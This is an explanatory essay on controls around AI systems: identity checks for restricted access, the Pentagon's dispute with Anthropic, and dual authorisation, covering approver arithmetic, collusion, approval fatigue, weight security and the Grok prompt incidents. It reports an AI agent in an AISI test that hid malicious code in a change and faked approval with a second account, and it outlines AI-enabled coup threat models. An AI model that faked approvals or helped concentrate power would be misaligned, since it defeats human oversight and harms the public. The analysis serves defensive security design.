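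People outside these programmes may also have to identify themselves. Anthropic asks for ID before some uses and as part of what it calls routine integrity checks. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* tells ordinary users that the company occasionally requests a government ID and makes no exceptions. Neither company describes a check that every user must pass.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it may remove members who serve customers without approval. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its limit on users loses this access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval when they switch off the required login protection. Switching it back on does not restore the approval. The person must verify their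 identity again and reapply, and may be refused.

After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI also withdrew access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and told the users to apply again under the current rules.

It is unclear how much misuse these programmes prevent. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the extra checks are not expected to stop all of it and describes them as an addition to the other safeguards. Neither company's description of its programme states how many abusers the checks have turned away.

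### Privacy, exclusion and stolen access

When Anthropic began asking for passports, some users feared it would store their data and use it for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its safety and legal obligations, does not train models on it, and leaves the images with Persona, the company that runs the checks. But Anthropic can open those records, for instance to review an appeal, and may have to disclose them if it receives a valid legal demand. Limiting how Anthropic uses the data also does not protect it if someone breaks into Persona's systems.

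A provider can reduce the damage from a leak by asking fewer people for identity documents. If only the forty virologists have to verify themselves, a leak exposes forty passports instead of ten thousand. This does less to protect the people who are checked, because the provider then holds both their identity and a record of their work. A security researcher's record may describe unfixed flaws, which would make it worth stealing. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control.

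Identity checks can also exclude people who lack the right documents. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs, temporary paper IDs or student cards, so an honest refugee with temporary papers could fail. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it requires individual members to own a physical security key. The usual reply is that people who fail can keep using the ordinary service, which is enough for a student but leaves a virologist who needs the restricted function unable to do part of her job. Her employer may be able to help, since an organisation that Anthropic has approved can add staff without a new application, but a freelancer does not have this option.

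Some people with valid documents also fail to get access. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported passing the identity check but still being told the account was ineligible. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. This is one complaint, and OpenAI may have had an undisclosed reason. Its support staff cannot override such decisions or explain the checks behind them.

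Even a fairly accurate check turns away many honest people, because most applicants are honest. Suppose a thousand honest people and ten abusers apply, and the check stops 90% of the abusers but also 5% of the honest people. It keeps out nine abusers and fifty honest applicants, and lets one abuser in. Refusing fifty honest people may well be worth it when the capability is help with attacks on a power grid, but it probably isn't for help with ordinary malware analysis. This is a good reason to ask for less evidence at the lower tiers.

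Tiered access can be criticised for strengthening companies that are already dominant. The first partners in Project Glasswing were mostly large firms, and they received the best tool months before smaller competitors. But these firms maintain software that billions of people depend on, so one repair by Apple protects more people than one by a small company. That justifies starting with them, and their advantage should shrink as access widens.

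The early partners' advantage has shrunk only partly. Maintainers of free software and independent researchers can now apply to Anthropic for Defense Access. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. It also needs background checks, devices it controls and strong login protection, which a large company probably already has. The early partners keep a clear advantage at the highest tier. In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* let Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without fresh approval for current models, while everyone else faced an in-depth review with the US government.

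Vetting also makes an approved account more valuable to a thief, who gains the access its owner was approved for. Providers therefore make logins harder to steal and make stolen ones expire sooner. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported the new login rule for individual members, for whom OpenAI specifies a key that nobody can copy off the physical device. A remote thief therefore cannot simply reuse a leaked password. Software often logs in with an access key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Anthropic requires members of its programme who use such keys to replace them at least every seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average, instead of until someone notices the theft. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

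Strong login requirements can lock out legitimate users. A member of OpenAI's programme who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. Strong logins also don't stop an approved person from willingly lending or selling access, since the login is genuine. To catch that, the provider has to notice that the account's use no longer fits its stated purpose.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

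Students and small companies have to accept a provider's conditions or go elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold a far more powerful operator to its conditions: the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Lawfare reported that the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed in January 2026 that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

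Anthropic refused to relax the two prohibitions. On 3 March Hegseth determined that buying from the company posed a supply-chain risk, and the department excluded Claude from its systems, including those that contractors supply. The law he used covers the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way, which left the department unsure whether the model would work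 when needed. The majority rejected the claim that the government had punished Anthropic for its views. It concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supports regulating AI.

Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government dissatisfied with Claude could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The law requires the department to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Declining to buy Claude would not by itself have kept it out of systems that contractors build for the department, but a clause in their contracts might have done so without labelling Anthropic a risk.

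A federal court in California had already reached a very different conclusion about a parallel designation under another law, finding that it was unconstitutional retaliation. The court noted that the department had kept negotiating for a contract with the company after taking action against it, which would be unusual if the department suspected the company of sabotage.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

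The appeals ruling leaves a provider free to keep its restrictions but makes doing so riskier, since the provider can lose the customer, its contractors' business with that customer and some of its reputation. The case for letting governments decide is that elected leaders answer to voters and courts for how they use force, whereas a company's executives do not. A commander also has good reason to avoid a tool that may refuse in the middle of an operation.

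However, a provider may be the only outsider able to stop misuse by a government's own leaders. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the operator is the first to judge what is lawful, and the provider has no narrower purpose to compare the use against. In a related example, Anthropic said in October that its programme for security specialists takes a more cautious approach to organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

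A provider can restrict a government operator by contract, but it then has to find out about a breach and persuade the operator to stop. Training the model to refuse is more dependable because it requires neither step. However, the majority counted Claude's built-in refusals as evidence that Anthropic was a risk, so under this ruling, training a model to refuse gives the government stronger grounds to exclude the provider than a contractual restriction does.

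## Dual authorisation: how it works and when a second approver helps

Least privilege still leaves some people with dangerous powers. The biology assistant's administrator must be able to edit its instructions, and access control that allows him to make honest edits also allows him to make malicious ones. Under dual authorisation, he can propose an edit but can't make it without a second person's approval.

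NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists dual authorisation as control AC-3(2) in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An organisation chooses which commands or other actions to protect, and its systems must not execute them without "the approval of two authorized individuals". NIST also calls this two-person control and describes it as a way to reduce the risk from insiders. A rule that requires more than two people is called multi-party authorisation.

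The same rule protects against outsiders who steal an insider's login. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, which describes a feature of the company's data storage service, gives the example of an attacker who takes over one administrator's account and disables the encryption keys, so that nobody can read the data. Snowflake requires at least one other person to approve such an action, so the requester can be one of only two people who agree to it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, requires at least two approvals from a team of three to twenty people.

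### Related controls

Separation of duties divides a job among several people so that none of them can do all of it. The NIST text in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* gives the example of keeping the staff who run access control away from the audit functions. At the biology company, the administrator would edit the instructions and another employee would look after the logs. The administrator could not delete the record of a malicious edit, but he could still make one, because each employee acts alone within their own part of the job. Dual authorisation instead requires two people to approve the same command.

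Review after the event also involves a second person, who checks the command once it has run. Nobody has to wait for approval, and this is often good enough for changes that someone can reverse. If the administrator rewrites the instructions at noon and a reviewer notices at one o'clock, students have had an hour of bad answers, but the company can restore the old text. Review comes too late if an insider at the provider copies the model's weights, because the provider can't reverse the copying.

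Many people now confirm commands that an AI agent proposes to run. Only one human decides in this arrangement, and the AI is not an authorised person, so it is not dual authorisation even though both take part. A person who wants to misuse the system will approve his own dangerous command.

### Nuclear origins

The best-known two-person rules protect nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes an early case from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. US destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, whose captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. The three senior officers on board all had to agree, and one, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. That year President Kennedy ordered technical controls on some 7,000 US nuclear weapons held at NATO commands. Two officers must each turn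 a key to launch a US intercontinental missile.

Nuclear command also helped to inspire secret sharing, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979. It enforces the rule mathematically, so nobody has to trust a machine to count the approvals. To let any two of five people recover a secret number, the person setting up the scheme marks the number on the vertical axis of a graph, draws a random line through it, and gives each of the five a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two of them can combine their points to redraw the line and find the number. One point alone reveals nothing about the number, because a line can be drawn from it to any number on the axis.

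Secret sharing protects a key better than it controls what people do with it. An administrator who controls the approval software still cannot work out the key. But once two people have combined their shares to recover the key, whoever holds it can use it again for something the two never discussed.

### From request to record

Suppose the biology company names five approvers and requires two of them to agree to any change in the assistant's instructions. An edit then goes through five steps:

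1. The administrator requests the edit and gives a reason, while the system holds the command. In Snowflake's version, as Classmethod (2026) describes it, the system first blocks the command, and approvers receive a notification only after the requester has sent a business justification. A stated reason gives them something to check. "Correct the units in answers about dilution" would not explain an edit that turns off a filter.
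2. Approvers who are independent of the administrator examine the request. They should not report to him, and they need their own logins. They also need to see the exact change, because he wrote the summary.
3. Each approval applies only to that exact command and only for a limited time. Otherwise the administrator could obtain approval for a harmless edit and then substitute another. The system can prevent this by computing a hash of the proposed text and checking, just before execution, that the text still produces the same hash. The time limit stops him from saving an approval until circumstances have changed. At AWS, a request fails if too few approvers agree before the session expires.
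4. The system executes the command. AWS does so automatically, using the requester's own permissions, so the approvers cannot give him a power he did not already have.
5. The system records the request, the votes and the result. AWS logs every request and approval. The participants must not be able to alter this record.

An administrator who cannot edit the instructions alone might try to change the approval rule instead, or add a friend to the list of approvers. To prevent this, AWS makes approval teams "self-protecting", so that changes to an active team need that team's own approval. The administrator might also log in to the underlying machine and change the instructions there. Google is working to remove direct human access to the systems that run its services, so that staff can change them only through controlled tools. It notes that this requires resilient approval systems.

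### The arithmetic of several approvers

Suppose that in a given year an attacker has a 2% chance of gaining control of any one approver's vote, whether by bribery, threats or a stolen login, and that what happens to one approver has no bearing on the others. With *n* approvers, each with a chance *p*, the probability that the attacker controls at least *m* votes is:

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from *m* to *n*

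C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. For two votes out of five, it is easier to subtract from 1 the chance of controlling none and the chance of controlling exactly one: 1 − 0.98^5 − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98^4, which is about 0.38%.

If one approval were enough, the attacker's chance of success would be 9.6%, because he could use whichever of the five he managed to control. Requiring a second approval makes success twenty-five times less likely, and requiring a third makes it about fifty times less likely again.

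These large gains depend on the approvers being independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a single event that gives the attacker all five votes. Under a rule requiring two approvals, the attacker's chance of getting enough votes rises from 0.38% to 1% + 99% × 0.38%, or about 1.4%. The table also shows the probability that enough approvers would be available if each were reachable 90% of the time.

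| Approvals required from five people | Attacker controls enough votes | The same, with a 1% shared event | Enough approvers reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 10.5% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 1.4% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 1.0% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.00008% | 1.0% | 92% |

With the shared event, a third approval only lowers the risk from 1.4% to 1.0%, and a fourth makes almost no difference. An organisation that already requires two approvals will usually gain more by making the shared event less likely than by adding another.

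The table describes an attacker who starts with no votes, but a rogue administrator may already have one. If he is among the five approvers and his own request counts as an approval, he needs only one of the other four, and his chance of success is 7.8%. If he may not vote on his own request, he needs two of the other four, and his chance falls to 0.23%. Requiring a third approval while still counting his own would give the same 0.23%, since he would again need two others.

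The company could also have the system pick two approvers at random and accept no substitutes. The attacker would then need approval from those two, and his chance of success would fall from 0.38% to 0.04%. But both would be reachable only 81% of the time.

Approvers' absences are also correlated, since people sleep at the same hours and take the same holidays. If each of the five has a 30% chance of answering at three in the morning, the company will reach at least two of them less than half the time. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends sending a test request every 90 days to find approvers who no longer respond.

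### Emergency override

Suppose the assistant starts giving students dangerous laboratory instructions at three in the morning and only one administrator is awake. An emergency override would let him act immediately without a second approver, while the system alerted his colleagues and recorded what he did. NIST has a separate control for this, AC-3(10), and says that threats to human life may call for it. The organisation must define in advance who may use the override and under what conditions.

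An earlier wording of the dual authorisation control, reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, did not require a second approval when an immediate response was needed to protect public or environmental safety. Under the current wording, organisations are only asked to consider the risk that dual authorisation creates in such cases.

With an override, an attacker needs to control only one of the people who can use it. If two employees can use the override and each has the same 2% chance of falling under an attacker's control, the chance that at least one does is about 4%, roughly ten times the risk under the two-of-five rule that the override bypasses. Recording each use helps to catch the person afterwards but does not undo the command.

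The company can reduce this risk by limiting what the override does. It might let one person switch the assistant off, but still require two to switch it back on or loosen its safeguards. A malicious shutdown would inconvenience ten thousand users, but it would not give anybody dangerous help. The company can also make the emergency permission expire automatically, as NIST suggests for emergency accounts.

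### When one event reaches every approver

The table's 1% figure for the shared event is invented, but such events happen. In February 2026 AWS (2026) announced a change to stop administrators of its login system from bypassing multi-party approval. These administrators could reset approvers' credentials and vote in their names, so a team of twenty offered no more protection against such an administrator than a team of three. Approvers now must enter a six-digit code that AWS emails to them. This works as long as the same administrator cannot also read their email.

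Dual authorisation can also fail when someone threatens both approvers. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the managers to help and took £26 million. The rule made the crime harder because the thieves had to coerce two people, but one gang could organise both kidnappings.

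Insiders sometimes conspire without coercion. Bunn and Sagan report that conspiracies among insiders made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. Yet when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

If the administrator and both approvers report to the same executive, that executive may be able to get all three to agree without bribing or threatening anyone. At least one approver should therefore be someone whose pay and job the executive does not control, which is hard to arrange when the executive runs the company.

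### Two officials and a bribe

Requiring two people to agree is also a standard recommendation against corruption, usually called the four-eyes principle. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it on 192 participants in Munich. A briber could send an official up to 12 points, which the experiment tripled. The official could reject the bribe, or accept it and then either do nothing or return the favour. Returning the favour took 4 points from the official, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from outsiders. The outsiders were other participants in most sessions and the charity Doctors without Borders in the rest. Everyone played ten rounds with the same partners.

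In some sessions, two officials decided together. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that didn't produce agreement, the honest choice stood, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

With a single official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two officials, the rate rose to 47% when each received the full bribe and to 42% when they split it. If the two had decided independently, as the formula assumes, the rate could not have risen, because a deal needed both of them. It would have fallen to about 6% if every deal had been equally likely to succeed.

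Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better at working out how to make money. Officials who returned favours could expect more bribes over the ten rounds. Arguments about profit dominated the discussions and displaced concern for the people the deal would hurt.

The result shows that a veto does little when both people profit from not using it. But the experiment left out much of what makes collusion risky for a real insider. Nobody could report the officials, and a fixed cost of 4 points represented the risk of punishment. Both officials also received the bribe automatically, whereas a rogue administrator would have to approach a colleague, who might report him.

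Other experiments have had mixed results. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side. This had no effect when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten's *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* cites a 2015 experiment by Frank and colleagues in which the principle increased corruption.

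The evidence is more encouraging when the second person can report wrongdoing. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present, because participants expected the monitor to expose them. An approver should therefore be able to report a suspicious request safely as well as reject it, and should gain nothing if the command runs.

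NIST also suggests rotating the duty among approvers to make collusion harder. Schikora's officials kept the same partner for all ten rounds, which gave them time to build trust. If the administrator does not know who will review his request, he has to win over several colleagues in advance, and any of them he approaches might report him.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Approvers can also fail without corruption, because each relies on the others. In 2007 a US Air Force crew mistakenly flew six live nuclear missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. If each of five independent checks misses such an error one time in ten, all five should miss it only once in 100,000 times. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains how all five failed on the same day. The storage handlers' schedule was out of date, and the ground crew moved the missiles before the inspection was finished. The crew that should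 have inspected the warheads did not look at them. The driver called in the missiles' numbers, but nobody at the control centre checked them, and the navigator did not look at the wing that carried the live weapons. The airmen had replaced the official procedures with their own informal checklist.

Scott Sagan had warned about this kind of failure three years earlier, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites, and Sagan argued that more guards could mean less security. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out Sagan's three reasons. An extra guard may be working with the terrorists and defeat the whole force from inside. Guards may make less effort because they expect colleagues to act, which Sagan calls social shirking. And an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks, which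 he calls overcompensation.

A longer list of approvers gives an attacker more potential accomplices. If the biology company lets any two of ten people approve a change, instead of any two of five, it will find approvers more easily, but the attacker's chance of controlling two votes rises from 0.38% to 1.6%.

Social shirking matters most when every approver has a veto, since each can hope that another will use it. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines the numbers Sagan used to illustrate the effect. In Sagan's example, a guard working alone has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. The chance that at least one guard succeeds is then 84% with two guards, 83% with three, 56% with five and zero with six.

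Bunn objected that nobody had published data on how strong the effect is. If each additional guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the combined chance peaks at about 92% with five guards. If the reduction is only 5%, the combined chance approaches 100%. Bunn also pointed out that a larger force makes a two-person rule possible.

Bunn's objection is a good one, but a second guard makes the site safer in all of his versions and Sagan's. Adding the second guard would make the site less safe only if having a partner cut each guard's effectiveness from 75% to below 50%. Shirking is therefore a stronger argument against adding a fourth or fifth approver than against adding a second.

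Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's mechanisms and found that accomplices could make a larger guard force less secure. In the simulation, shirking also wasted effort and made the accomplice problem worse. These results follow from Sagan's assumptions, so they don't show how often real guards shirk.

### Approval fatigue

Approvers can also stop reading requests because they see too many, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone does not show that users were careless.

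An experiment that Anthropic describes in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 13.6% rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

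If two people this careless both had to approve every command, and each decided independently, a dangerous one would still get through 75% of the time, compared with 86% for one person. Requiring approval from any two of five people could be worse than having a single approver. If all five see the request and rejections do not count, at least two will approve a dangerous command 99.8% of the time. A single rejection should therefore stop the command, at least until somebody has looked into it, although this also lets any one approver obstruct legitimate work.

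The experiment also roughly tests whether two different kinds of check fail independently. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of these if their decisions had been independent of the classifier's, but they caught only 6. Their catch rate was almost three times as high for the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. Apparently some commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous. Together, the two checks would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

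These numbers probably exaggerate how careless a designated approver would be. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing the prompts with its classifier, which lets Claude work for longer without interruption. The study tested individuals confirming an AI's routine commands, whereas under dual authorisation designated colleagues examine a rare one.

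People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those plans were presumably poor rather than dangerous, but users had evidently read them. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An organisation that uses dual authorisation should therefore reserve it for a small number of serious commands and show approvers what each one would change.

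A dual authorisation system also has to stop people from turning off the approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used a mode that skips the prompts or set the program to stop prompting for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Two busy approvers might likewise give standing approval to all of the administrator's edits, which would let him act alone again.

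AWS's test requests show whether approvers respond, but not whether they read what they approve. An organisation could test this by adapting Anthropic's experiment. It could occasionally send approvers a request for an obviously dangerous change, set up so that approving it does nothing, and count how many reject it.

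## Which AI commands should need several people's approval

Approval fatigue limits how many commands an organisation can protect well. A command is a good candidate for approval by several people if it could do severe harm that nobody could undo in time, and if one person could otherwise run it alone.

Whether the harm can be undone in time depends on how soon somebody notices it. The biology assistant answers about 2,000 questions an hour. Restoring the old text after a bad edit is equally easy at any point, but the company must also correct the bad answers. It has about 2,000 to correct if a reviewer catches the edit after an hour, and about 16 million if nobody notices for eleven months. A command that hides its effects therefore needs more protection than one whose effects are visible to everybody.

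As AI takes over more work, one person can do more alone. Training a large model now takes many teams, so a rogue executive can hardly do it in secret. If AI systems did most of that work, the executive might not need anyone else.

| Command | Harm if someone misuses it | Can anyone undo it? | Case for several approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | A thief can run the model without the provider's safeguards | No | Strong |
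| Switching off a safeguard | Everyone it covered may get dangerous help | Quickly, once somebody notices | Strong if it covers many people |
| Editing a live system prompt | Every user may get false or slanted answers | Mostly, within hours | Strong for a large public service, weaker for a small one |
| Acting on a face match | The wrong person may lose their liberty | Only partly | Strong before an arrest, weaker before a polite question |
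| Directing armed systems | Deaths, or a seizure of power | No | Strong for large forces and for any use at home |

### Copying the weights

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for a much broader rule than this test, with two-party control over every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Nobody would have standing access to critical systems. An employee who needed access would ask a coworker for it, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic thought even small AI companies could do this.

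The company's later security reports describe a narrower rule. By May 2025, when Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard called ASL-3, an employee who needed the weights had to log in with a physical security key, justify the request and get a second person's authorisation on the spot. The permission expired automatically. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the rule covered weights and "other sensitive resources", without listing them. The rule was still among the company's ten main controls in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten and didn't say which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the approval rule has exceptions.

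Under this rule, people approve access, whereas under dual authorisation in the strict sense they approve one exact command. An employee given an hour's access to debug the model might use it to copy the model instead. Anthropic therefore also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second. Copying everything would take 23 days, and an hour's access would yield less than 0.2% of the weights. In 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary.

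The approval rule is meant to make the theft of a single employee's login less likely to expose the weights. Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop a determined employee. It puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, and defines them as insiders who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. That definition includes everyone eligible to use the approval process.

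*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company probably fails to meet even the narrower promise. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, including any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three offer Claude through their own clouds, and an approval rule inside Anthropic does not bind their staff. Anthropic responds by requiring such partners to run equivalent controls, including approval for access to model deployments.

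Leaders are the hardest insiders to restrict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, developers should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with maximum access could not do catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring that cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

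An internal rule does little to restrict a chief executive who can waive it, so someone outside the company may have to enforce it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, examines seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compares four ways to secure AI developers. A law backed by audits, inspections and penalties would set the strictest requirements and burden companies most. Conditions on federal contracts would reach only developers that want to sell to the government. An industry certificate would give companies a weaker reason to take part, and self-regulation would let each company choose its own practices.

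RAND's comparison covers security in general, but the differences matter for two-party control. An inspector could ask to see approval records and test whether an executive can bypass the system, whereas under self-regulation the executive decides whether anyone tests it.

### Switching off a safeguard

From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who gave Anthropic feedback on its models used those models without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 contractors, vetted only by the firms that supplied them, had some 133 million exchanges with the models. A single setting had switched off the classifiers and stopped the system from logging their flags, so nothing reached a reviewer. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, it found 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from authorised testing, and no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

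A second approver might not have prevented this, because an exemption for contractors can sound routine. The approver would have needed a request that listed everything the setting turned off, including the logging. Separate switches for the filter and its log would have been better still, because nobody could then have turned off both with one command. An expiry date would also have helped. If the exemption had lapsed every thirty days, somebody would have had to renew it about eleven times and could have asked each time why it existed.

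Many changes to safeguards are changes to code, and AI now writes much of that code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that enters Anthropic's production systems. Claude also helps review routine changes. If one employee asks Claude for a change and Claude approves it, only one person is involved. That may be enough for a minor change, such as a new button, but two people need to understand a command that switches off a safeguard.

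An approval system must also verify that its approvers are people. In July 2026, during a test by AISI, an AI agent with internet access proposed a change to an outside software project and hid malicious code in it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the agent then used a second account it controlled to fake approval. A system that only counts accounts would have recorded two parties. Requiring each approver to touch a physical security key makes approval much harder for software to fake.

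### The Grok incident

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an edit to the system prompt (the standing instructions) of the chatbot Grok went live. For several hours, the edit caused Grok to bring up "white genocide" in answer to unrelated questions on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of these questions, which were about the name of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match.

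Someone later deleted many of the replies. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then blamed an unauthorised edit that broke company policy, but did not name the person responsible.

In February, a similar edit had briefly stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI reversed that edit and blamed an employee who had made it without approval. The company's review step did not stop the May edit, so the live system could evidently still run a prompt that nobody had approved. Under dual authorisation, the system itself would have blocked the prompt.

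xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. Platformer welcomed the publication of the prompts but doubted that xAI would follow through.

xAI did start publishing prompts that month. The evidence on the other promises is less encouraging. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic replies. xAI explained that a change to the surrounding code had unexpectedly added outdated instructions to the ones Grok received, and that this change had been live for about sixteen hours. xAI did not call it unauthorised, so the rule against unreviewed edits may have held. The monitoring plainly did not work well, since a team watching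 day and night should have noticed such replies much sooner.

The July failure also shows that protecting the prompt file is not enough. A program assembles the text the model receives, and a change to that program can alter Grok's instructions without changing the approved file. The system should therefore compare the assembled instructions with the approved version just before using them. Publishing the file on GitHub does not solve this problem either, because readers cannot see which instructions the live system is using.

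Requiring two approvers for every prompt edit would be burdensome, because companies change their prompts constantly. Platformer cites an analysis of Claude's system prompt, then 17,000 words long, which found many small fixes for problems discovered after release. To keep approvers from skimming, a company could collect minor edits into one weekly change and have two people read it carefully. For urgent fixes, it could let one person restore an earlier approved version, which cannot introduce anything new.

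### Acting on a face match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. These systems identify people by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner.

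The exception is wide, because EU or national law can remove the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The argument for this is that a suspect may leave a railway station before a second officer has looked at the match. But these are also the uses in which a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty. A stadium that checks faces against a list of banned fans, where the law allows that, cannot use the exception, even though a false match there would usually mean only that a customer is turned away.

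The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed it and the Act's other requirements for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

Two people checking a face match are judging a fact, rather than deciding whether a command should run. They can both be honest and careful and still make the same mistake. A system that searches a million faces returns the person who looks most like the one in the picture, so when it is wrong, both checkers may be looking at a real lookalike. Checking separately helps only by making the second checker less likely to simply agree with the first. To catch a lookalike, at least one checker should look for evidence other than the face, such as whether the person was in another city that day.

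### Armed systems and seizures of power

The most ambitious argument for multi-party authorisation comes from Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that AI could let one person, or a very small group, take over a country. Their case for spreading control over armed AI systems can be set out in six steps:

1. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse.
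2. AI will become able to replace those people.
3. Armies and governments will use it to do so.
4. AI systems can be built to obey one person.
5. That person could then seize power without needing anyone's cooperation.
6. Control over armed AI systems should therefore be divided, for instance by requiring several people to approve their orders.

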